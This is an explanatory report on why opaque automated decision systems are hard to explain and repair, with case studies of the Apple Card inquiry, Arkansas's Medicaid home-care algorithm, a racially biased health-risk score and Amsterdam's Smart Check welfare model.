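# How unexplainable AI decisions hinder repair and affect public trust

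## What it means to explain a decision system and to repair one

Automated decision systems are computer programs that institutions use to decide, or to help officials decide, whom to hire, lend to, treat, admit, pay or investigate. Some apply rules that people wrote, but many now apply patterns that a machine-learning program found in past cases, and those patterns can be hard to put into words. A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out why it produced a result. Critics of opaque systems say that developers cannot correct them, that the people they affect cannot contest them, and that the public stops trusting the institutions that run them. These claims are empirical, and any of them could be false for a given system.

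Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for an output in terms that a particular person can use. Interpretability is how well the people who study or build a model can understand its internal workings. An engineer may understand a model well while a rejected applicant learns nothing about why they were turned down.

### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a credit card because a model scored her too low. She wants to know why she did not get the card and what would have to change for her to get it, so that she can contest the decision or do better next time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists these among the standard questions people ask AI systems, as "Why Not" and "How to be That".

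The clerk who takes her call, by contrast, has to defend a decision that somebody else's software made. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a paper on what workers need from workplace AI, calls such a worker an "explainer-of-record", the person who answers to the customer on the institution's behalf, often for a decision that the worker can neither fully understand nor meaningfully repair. The clerk needs reasons that hold up when repeated to a customer over the phone.

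The developer wants to know which component misbehaved, a component being any part of the system that can carry a fault: the data, an input, a threshold, the surrounding software. Developers use explanations for debugging, for choosing inputs and for improving training data, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). "Your debts are high for your income" may be a good answer for the applicant. It is nearly worthless to the developer, who needs to know whether the model gives debt the right importance in the first place. (Auditors and regulators want something else again. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) describes a community that looks past technical quality for assurances of fairness and legal compliance.)

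In practice, one of these explanations can be available without another. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. 9to5Mac reported that Hansson asked how anyone could rule out a fault in the algorithm "when no one can explain how this decision was made".

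The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) records that the bank, at the regulator's request, identified the factors behind its decision on everyone who had complained to the department, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The department also ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores and histories. The bank could therefore retrieve its reasons, but neither the customer nor the agent had them. The law was not much help, because it required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit.

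### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state conceals how the system works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when they have them. The third is complexity, where a model combines so many quantities that even specialists cannot follow it.

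Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, found three obstacles to explaining AI decisions in public bodies: secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. American courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but its maker kept the method private, so ProPublica reporters had to compare its scores with what defendants later did. A judge who receives such a score probably cannot assess the data and assumptions behind it, and so may take it at face value. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation and can contain millions of weights, so a reader would learn very little from seeing them all.

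It matters which source is at work, because fixing one leaves the others in place. Rotterdam, for example, used a model to pick welfare recipients for re-examination, and in 2019 the model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations. The city later gave the code to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, who published it with the model file and the training data. This left little secrecy, but the model was still complex. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, describe it as a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, with 315 inputs. They tried a standard method for answering the "How to be That" question, which searches for a change in a person's data that would flip the result. Some of its answers changed up to 70 inputs at once, which no welfare recipient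 could act on.

### How training produces a decision

A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record holds inputs (facts such as income or missed payments) and a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. The training program makes predictions, compares them with the labels, and adjusts a set of numbers called weights until the errors stop shrinking. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum, calculated by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. The institution then picks a threshold and, for example, approves everyone who scores above it.

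Faults can enter at any of these steps. The label may differ from what the institution cares about. The sample may be skewed. Rotterdam's training data came from investigations whose targets officials had chosen, so it probably over-represented the groups they already suspected. An input may be a proxy for another fact. For example, a college name can reveal an applicant's race even after the developer has deleted the race column. If the threshold is badly placed, the system refuses the wrong people even if every weight is sound.

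Much of the system is also ordinary software. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, estimates that learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system. It gives the example of an input that the software logged incorrectly between two dates in September. A fault like that is in a specific place, and once somebody finds it, an engineer can fix it without understanding the model's weights.

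### Why a learned fault may have no single address

Faults in the weights are harder. Suppose a lender's model uses a rating of the applicant's neighbourhood and a rating of her college, and suppose that in every past record the two ratings are equal. Training might settle on

score = 0.6 × neighbourhood + 0.4 × college.

It might equally end up with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Since the ratings always match, both versions give an applicant with ratings of 0.8 a score of 0.8, and they agree about everyone else in the records too. An auditor who suspects that the college rating is a proxy for race and reads the weights would conclude that college contributes 40% of the score in one version and 90% in the other, even though the two versions make identical predictions.

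The obvious repair, deleting the college rating and retraining the system, changes no predictions because the neighbourhood rating then takes a weight of 1.0. If race could be inferred from the college rating, it can be inferred just as well from the neighbourhood rating, so any discrimination continues.

| Case | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 | College deleted, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
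| Both ratings 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both 0.8, college set to zero, no retraining | 0.48 | 0.08 | does not apply |
| Neighbourhood 1, college 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows an attempt at localisation, which means finding the component that causes a behaviour by changing that component and observing what happens. The test gives a correct answer about one set of weights, but retraining can make that answer obsolete.

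The versions first disagree in the bottom row. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant from a highly rated neighbourhood and a poorly rated college gets the card under one set of weights and is refused under the other. The past records contained nobody like her, so they give no basis for choosing between the two decisions. In reviewing earlier research, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that individuals in such situations bear the consequences of an arbitrary choice between defensible models.

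Sculley and colleagues summarized the general lesson as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Adding an input, removing one, or altering the range of values it takes can shift the weights on all the others. Changing the learning settings or the selection of data can do the same. They also warned that many methods, given two correlated inputs, credit both equally or even pick the one that has no causal role. The model then fails when the inputs are no longer correlated.

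Real inputs seldom move together perfectly, as they do in the toy case, but the problem is broader. When many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret, a difficulty Leo Breiman introduced as the Rashomon effect in 2001. Breiman suggested combining the models, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many different combinations may fit well too. For each of 81 datasets, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ranked the inputs by their importance in each of the ten best models. In one dataset, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another with nearly identical accuracy, though the ranks of many other inputs changed only modestly.

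*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared models that predict reoffending and found that similarly accurate models with different coefficients could agree about individual inmates much more often than the worst-case bound guarantees. This is reassuring for inmates, whose scores depend less on chance in training, but it helps developers less because predictions can be stable even when the weights are not, as in the two-input example.

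*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) draws a hopeful conclusion from the same phenomenon: when many models perform about equally well, some tend to be simple, so an institution can choose a readable one without losing accuracy. Busuioc cites models with two or three inputs that match COMPAS, which uses 137. Some newer designs, such as explainable boosting machines, also show each input's contribution separately. These are real advantages, but readable weights can still mislead, as the two in the lender's model do.

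### Retraining, selective correction and verification

The statement "Nobody can fix a black box" conflates three claims: that developers of an opaque system cannot retrain it, cannot correct it selectively, and cannot verify that a correction worked.

An unexplainable model can usually still be retrained, because retraining takes data, labels and computing power but does not require anyone to understand the resulting model. Rotterdam, for example, periodically retrained its 315-input model. The exceptions come mostly from secrecy or lost records. An agency that bought a sealed product has to ask the vendor to retrain it, and a developer who no longer has the training data cannot repeat the process.

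Opacity does hinder selective correction, which means removing one fault while leaving the rest of the behaviour alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses why fixing one misleading input can make a model worse for some people. In a simplified linear model, each input that points towards the right answer adds to the margin, each one that points away subtracts from it, and the model is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that sound evidence of repayment counts 2, the applicant's postcode 3 and her type of phone 1.5. A creditworthy woman whose postcode counts against her and whose phone counts in her favour gets 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model approves her. A developer then rightly removes the phone input because it has nothing to do with repayment. Her margin falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the model now wrongly refuses her, because the phone had been offsetting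 the postcode. A creditworthy applicant whose postcode and phone both count against her moves from −2.5 to −1, which is nearer to a fair result but still a refusal.

Had the developer removed the postcode instead, the sound evidence would have outweighed any effect of the phone, and all the creditworthy applicants in the example would have passed. So it helps to know which component matters most. Alavi's method identifies it by altering one suspected input at a time and measuring how much the score changes, without reading the model's weights. In simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy, and image-recognition networks showed the same pattern. None of the tests involved a lender or a welfare office, and the method can only test inputs that a person or program already suspects. Researchers attempt a similar operation inside large neural networks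 on activation directions, which are patterns in the internal numbers that track a concept such as an applicant's gender.

Developers who cannot find the cause of a model's errors may train a second, smaller model to correct its output. Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such models a correction cascade and warn that it can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

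Verification is a separate matter, since outsiders can often check a system's results without seeing inside it, as New York's regulator did with its regression. But it is hard to know what to check. Rotterdam's model was biased against groups that only a combination of inputs describes, and the "single mother" profile took about five. The 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs and far more sets of five. The city had built tools to test the model for unequal effects, but according to Buszydlik and colleagues, the model's operators never actively applied them, which is a failure of management more than of mathematics. Alavi offers a statistical guarantee for repaired models, but it covers only the kinds of change that the developer tested, and it requires people to audit a sample of the altered training examples. The audit matters because in one noise-free simulation, a single bad example among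 1,000 reduced accuracy for the worst-served group to zero.

Even a verified repair, such as retraining the model, changes only future decisions. Remediation also includes redress, which means putting right the decisions the faulty system has already made, such as those about past applicants.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system or an institution, and trustworthiness is whether it deserves that reliance. The two differed in the Apple Card affair, where the regulator found no unlawful bias but concluded, as Banking Dive reported, that a perceived lack of transparency had undermined consumers' trust in fair credit decisions. People can also trust a system more than it deserves. An explanation may sound reasonable while misdescribing the model, and Buszydlik and colleagues list unwarranted trust among the known hazards of such explanations. A rise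 in trust after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argues in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that governments should restore the trustworthiness of their institutions before they insist on explainable algorithms. Public policies often rest on compromises that leave their aims vague, whereas an algorithm needs a precise objective, and explaining how the model works won't settle which aim was right. The doubt is then about the decision's legitimacy, meaning whether people, including those who lose by it, regard it as rightfully made. Private firms face this problem too. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) holds that lenders, employers and landlords act partly as agents of the public, because laws such as the ban on discrimination require their decisions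 to reflect the public's interests.

This leads to four questions about any system that has gone wrong. Was it opaque because of secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity, or some mixture? Did anyone establish the cause by changing the suspected component and seeing the behaviour change? Did the repair hold on new cases and for groups other than the one that prompted it? How did trust in the system change, measured separately from whether the system had become trustworthy?

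## Two faults that were found and corrected: Arkansas home care and an American health-risk score

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay carers who help disabled and elderly residents wash, dress, eat and move around at home. For about seventeen years, state nurses assessed disabled residents and used professional judgement to allot each of them up to 56 hours of care a week. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using software to set the hours instead.

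### How the software set a person's hours

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court described an assessment in which software used the answers to 286 questions to place each resident in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed allotment of between 6 and 81 hours of care a week. Nurses still visited residents, but a nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move anyone to another group.

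Brant Fries, a professor at the University of Michigan, had invented the system's sorting rules, which work like a flowchart. A private vendor supplied the software that applied them, and the department chose how many hours went with each group. Only about 60 of the answers counted. *ARChoices*, a 2017 client handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that represented many residents, lists some of them: scores from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence) on tasks such as eating, diagnoses such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, and treatments such as dialysis. For some people, a difference of one point on one of these answers meant losing dozens of hours a month.

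Seven residents later sued in state court. The percentages in the last column follow from the hours in the court's opinion.

| Plaintiff | Main conditions | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Louella Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Peggy Sanders | Heart failure, kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
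| Marcus Strope | Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winnie Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Dana Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Michael Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones testified that she had gone without food because she could not make her own meals, and that she had to stay in soiled clothing.

These seven were not typical. The department's May 2016 review of the programme found that the new method had cut hours for 47% of people, or about 4,000, and raised them for 43%. The plaintiffs argued that the most disabled people had lost the most. The department produced no figures on the size of the cuts or on who had lost hours, and it told a court that it did not regularly keep statistics on how many people's hours the method had cut.

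### Why nobody could say what had cut the hours

In December 2015 the department wrote to residents that the programme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". Neither this message nor the formal notice of the rule change mentioned the sorting method, although the proposed rule and the policy manual did.

Residents who asked the nurses got no explanation, because the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the division in charge and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm either, could not explain it, and knew of nobody in the department who could.

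Yet the algorithm took up only 16 printed pages, and its inventor understood it well. So it was opaque because it was kept secret from residents and the department lacked the expertise to understand it, not because it was too complex for specialists.

According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's allotment of hours. An expert could still trace why the flowchart had put Jones in her group, but the department could no longer produce the evidence that people in that group needed 19 hours rather than 30.

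Residents could appeal to a hearing officer, but nobody had told them the reason for the decision they were contesting. At one point before the first court ruling, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, counted 196 people who had appealed. Nine had won, most of them his firm's clients, on procedural grounds.

### How the errors came to light

Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs sued in federal court in May 2016. Judge D. P. Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claims for lack of standing, which left Jacobs as the only plaintiff. She was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube, and the department had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35.

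At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries whether he could sort a resident's assessment into a group himself. Fries did this with Jacobs's answers and got a different result from the software. As Legal Aid reported in *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016), the software had placed her in a less severe category than she belonged in. A lawyer for the state then told the court there had been a mistake and the department would restore her hours.

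The vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated in a report to the state that this omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He declined to call it an error because New York used the same version and he thought the more common version was only slightly better suited to Arkansas.

The error involving cerebral palsy was less open to dispute. The software did not code the diagnosis properly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours of care. The vendor's president accepted that the company had made a mistake. An engineer can fix this kind of fault in one place, but it had gone unnoticed while the department's own staff defended the results at appeal hearings.

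Officials then had to decide what to do about the people the software fault had already harmed. In internal emails, some suggested that residents who had not appealed had given up their right to object. De Liban asked how anybody could have appealed against a fault that the department had not noticed. One official eventually wrote that compensating the residents felt like the right thing to do. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, who is an interested party, credits press coverage with forcing the state to correct the errors.

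### What the courts ruled, and what replaced the method

Neither the federal nor the state court ruled that the algorithm allotted the wrong hours. In November 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claim of inadequate notice and barred the department from changing her hours until it explained the specific reasons in writing. But the court ruled for the state on the claim that it was deciding without "ascertainable standards", meaning standards that a resident could find out.

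The department promised to improve its notices for everyone and began to list which answers had changed since a person's last assessment. Then it resumed using the algorithm. The new notices explained the results better, but the calculation was still wrong. Tammy Dobbs, a resident with cerebral palsy whose hours had fallen from 56 to 32, got them back after the ruling and lost them again after the new notices were introduced. While she was appealing, the department quietly restored her hours, around the time the cerebral palsy fault came to light.

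The state courts ruled on how the department had adopted the rule. The seven plaintiffs won a temporary order in February 2017, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it that November because the public notice had left out the new method. On 14 May 2018, the trial court barred the department from using the method for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' own *Court Ordered Information*. The department tried an emergency rule, but the trial court blocked it and held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

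Nurses did not get their old discretion back. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* that a federal Medicaid official had told the state it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, the legislature told the department to get rid of the algorithm. Officials planned to switch to a new system from a different software supplier.

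Disputes over hours continued. In a later lawsuit, Legal Aid said that reduced hours had forced a woman to skip about one meal a day (*2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*). In 2023 the department settled a suit by three other residents over reduced and terminated services, and agreed to change its practices (*Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care cuts*, 2023). By then the programme served about 11,000 people.

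So the state dropped the faulty method without resolving the complaint behind the lawsuits. How much care a disability deserves is partly a budget decision, which correcting the software could not settle. This also makes it hard to tell how much the lack of explanation affected trust. Residents did not trust the department, but people who lose half their care would probably be angry even with a perfect explanation. The 43% whose hours rose couldn't explain the algorithm any better, and they did not lead the litigation.

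### A health score that was accurate about the wrong thing

The American health-risk score contained no coding error of this kind. Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses specially trained nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, published in *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan tested one widely used score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a business school's account of the research, the programme automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said.

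The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score, using the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the score had measured the need for care, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

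Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the score threshold at which patients were automatically identified for the programme. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

They then ran the same comparison on future medical costs, and there the gap disappeared. In symbols, with E standing for an average and s for any given score:

E[cost | score = s, Black] ≈ E[cost | score = s, white]

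E[illnesses | score = s, Black] > E[illnesses | score = s, white]

Together, the two lines suggest that the problem was the label. The developers had trained the model to predict a patient's health care costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally ill white patients because they receive less treatment.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly would predict $8,000 for both a white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. If the programme admits people with predicted costs of at least $9,000, a white patient qualifies with five illnesses, at $10,000, while a Black patient needs six. Because all these predictions are correct, a developer who checked them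 only against actual costs would find nothing wrong with the model.

Cost was a defensible choice because sicker people generally cost more to treat and, as Obermeyer pointed out, cost figures are available in many datasets and need no cleaning. But people who go without care cost less, even when they are sick. Their reasons can be practical, such as income, time and distance, or can involve a lack of trust. Scientific American notes that Black patients who sense bias in their doctors trust them less and are less likely to ask for extra care. Distrust of the health system therefore probably helped to lower the scores that decided who got extra help.

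### Retraining on illness, and what happened afterwards

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The two sides then tried other labels. One that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, although most accounts give 84%. This was also a proper test of the diagnosis, because the researchers changed the component they suspected and watched the behaviour change. Nobody had to interpret the model's weights. (Changing the label is a different repair from reweighting the training data, which Amsterdam tried on a welfare model.)

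More data about patients might have made matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding an input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the outcome the institution cares about. In the simple case where the prediction is linear in the new input, this happens when, among people with the same values for all the other inputs, the new input is correlated with the label and the real outcome in opposite directions.

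Their main example is policing, but the same reasoning applies to medicine. If two patients had the same medical bills last year and one lives far from any clinic, she probably had to be sicker to run up those bills. She is also likely to spend less next year than an equally ill patient who lives nearby. If her distance from the clinic lowers her expected costs overall, a model trained on cost will use it to lower her score, when her greater need should raise it. Using distance would improve the cost predictions, and the developer might well take that for progress. To notice the harm, someone needs data on illness, or at least a sound theory of how illness leads to medical bills.

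The 84% reduction comes from tests on patient records, so it does not show how many sick people got into a programme. There is much less public evidence on whether hospitals switched to the revised score or went back to the patients who had been passed over under the old one. In 2019 Obermeyer's team was still working with the developer. The published study did not name the company, and eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment. The American senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. A patient in 2019 could have read about the study without learning whether she had ever been ranked using this score, so she had little basis for trusting or distrusting her hospital.

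The method of checking algorithms has spread more widely than any single repair. A University of Chicago initiative founded in November 2019 began helping health systems list their algorithms and examine them for bias. According to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, a badly chosen label is often the cause when algorithms go wrong. In its *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth tells auditors to ask what information an ideal algorithm would provide before measuring the real one against that ideal.

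The check may not need much data either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, re-examined the cost problem. It found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, was enough to tell which of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions) would produce the least bias.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national data make a local fluke unlikely. Chronic illness is also an imperfect measure, because the records contain only diagnosed illnesses. People who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap was larger than 26%, and the new label still has some of the old problem.

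### What access each discovery required

To find the error in Jacobs's case, Fries needed her answers, the software's result and the rules as he had written them, but not the vendor's code. The residents had no practical way to gather all three, and the mathematics behind the cuts came out only after Legal Aid had sued. According to the case docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the court awarded $75,780 for 378.9 hours of legal work, plus $8,007.30 for depositions. Jacobs had died by then, so the money went to Legal Aid on behalf of her estate.

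The department could have done the same thing far more easily. It had the assessments and the results, and it could have asked Fries to sort a few dozen residents by hand before the launch.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues used a "rare opportunity" because it held the algorithm's predictions, the data and objective behind them, and detailed records of what happened to the patients. Outsiders seldom get this access. A patient has only her own records and usually does not know that a score exists. Hospitals that buy such a score already hold much of the data needed to check it, but they have to think of comparing the scores with illness rather than cost.

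According to a Brookings analysis, regulators can audit algorithms from the scores they produce, without "opening the black box" or exposing trade secrets. The health-risk score supports this, but only for detecting faults. Besides the scores, the auditor needs a record of the outcome that matters, broken down by group, and knowing what the model was built to predict helps greatly. Even then, only the manufacturer could retrain its product.

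Nobody could run the same audit in Arkansas because the department had not kept the figures. A simple table of average hours before and after the change, sorted by diagnosis, might have exposed a fault in the handling of cerebral palsy that affected hundreds of people. Jacobs could not have learned from it why she had lost 11 hours a week, because it would have shown only group averages. Somebody had to work through her own assessment to find that out.

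## Amsterdam's welfare model: explainable by design, biased again after repair

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model, Smart Check, whose individual results would be far easier to trace than those in Arkansas. It screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public, and wanted to show that a government could use such a model fairly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque alternatives, audited it for bias, hired consultants and asked welfare recipients for advice.

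The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* gives the reason for such a choice, stating that understandability is "often key for preventing discriminating effects by algorithms". Smart Check is a good test of that idea because anyone with access to the model could see exactly how it reached each score.

A flag did not mean a refusal, but investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. According to a city official's figures, more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would find more errors with fewer investigations, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too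 much has to pay it back.

### How the model scored an applicant

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. The 15 included whether someone had received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model scored each application, and any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

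Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released with Microsoft's software of that name. It calculates a sum:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as the number of addresses, that shows how much each value of the input adds to or subtracts from the total. The optional last group of terms covers pairs of inputs, for cases where, say, having many addresses means something different for a person who has received benefits before. The function g converts between the total and the final score.

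The training program builds the curves by making a tiny correction to each input's curve in turn, cycling through all the inputs many times. Because each correction is so small, the order of the inputs does not matter. After training, each curve works as a lookup table.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant starts at −0.2. Her earlier benefits add 0.3, her assets subtract 0.1 and her addresses add 0.5, for a total of 0.5. The usual conversion for a yes-or-no outcome, 1/(1 + e^−total), turns this into a score of 0.62, so the model flags her for investigation. A caseworker could tell her that without the contribution from her addresses, the total would be zero and the score 0.50, and the model would not flag her. Most complex models need a second program to explain a single score, and its explanation is approximate.

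Besides explaining single cases, developers can plot a curve to look for faults in the model, for instance a jump in risk at a certain level of assets for no good reason. Nori and colleagues compared the design's accuracy with that of four standard methods on five datasets, using default settings. It ranked first or joint first on four of the datasets.

A curve can be clear and still be flawed. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses the same type of model in engineering, cautions that its explanations will not necessarily make sense to an expert in the field. It proposes training the full model first and then letting experts prune or extend it, which may reduce accuracy. Amsterdam faced a further difficulty because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. Any bias against foreigners had to come through proxies whose own curves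 could look reasonable, so the city had to look for bias in the results.

### Four ways to measure the same bias

In its first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results by group and calculated four measures of fairness for the original model.

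| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate because flags on them were more often mistaken. The size of the gap also depends on the measure, with non-Dutch applicants 29% worse off by false positive share and 70% worse off by false positive rate.

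The measures disagree because the two groups had different base rates, the proportion of applications that did need investigating. In the table, wrongly flagged applicants were 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. About 40% of non-Dutch applicants therefore needed no investigation, which makes their base rate about 60%. The same calculation gives about 47% for Dutch applicants.

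Suppose the city had managed to equalise the first three measures. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flags 400, and 140 of those flags are wrong. The flagging rate is then 40% for both groups, the false positive share 14% and the false discovery rate 35%. But only about 403 of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 of the Dutch. An innocent non-Dutch applicant therefore has a 35% chance of being flagged and an innocent Dutch one a 26% chance. In general,

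false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate),

so when base rates differ, the two groups cannot have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate, unless the model makes no false accusations at all.

A city can sometimes narrow one gap between groups without widening the others, but it cannot close them all. Lighthouse Reports goes further, comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. But if Amsterdam had cancelled 41% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, their false positive rate would have fallen to the Dutch level, their false discovery rate would not have changed, and the gap in flagging rates would have shrunk from 18 percentage points to 3. The city would also have missed more cases, since correct flags would have fallen from 35% of non-Dutch applicants to 21%.

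The base rates are also uncertain because they rest on the judgement of city staff. If staff were too quick to see problems in foreigners' files, the real rates were closer together than the recorded ones, and part of the conflict between the measures would come from the labels.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share was also easier to calculate because the city only had to check the people it had flagged, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing who among the unflagged had made no errors.

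The city could also have defended a different choice. For an earlier model that looked for illegal holiday rentals, City of Amsterdam data scientists used the false positive rate and treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. The first Smart Check model, with a ratio of 1.70, would have failed that test.

### What reweighting did

The city itself found that the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this, so they reweighted the training data.

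Reweighting changes how much each past case counts during training. Suppose the records cover 500 people with Western nationalities, of whom 200 needed investigating, and 500 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 300 did. If nationality made no difference, 250 people in each group would have needed investigating. The standard technique weights each case by the expected number divided by the actual number.

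| Past cases (invented numbers) | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Western, did not need it | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, did not need it | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

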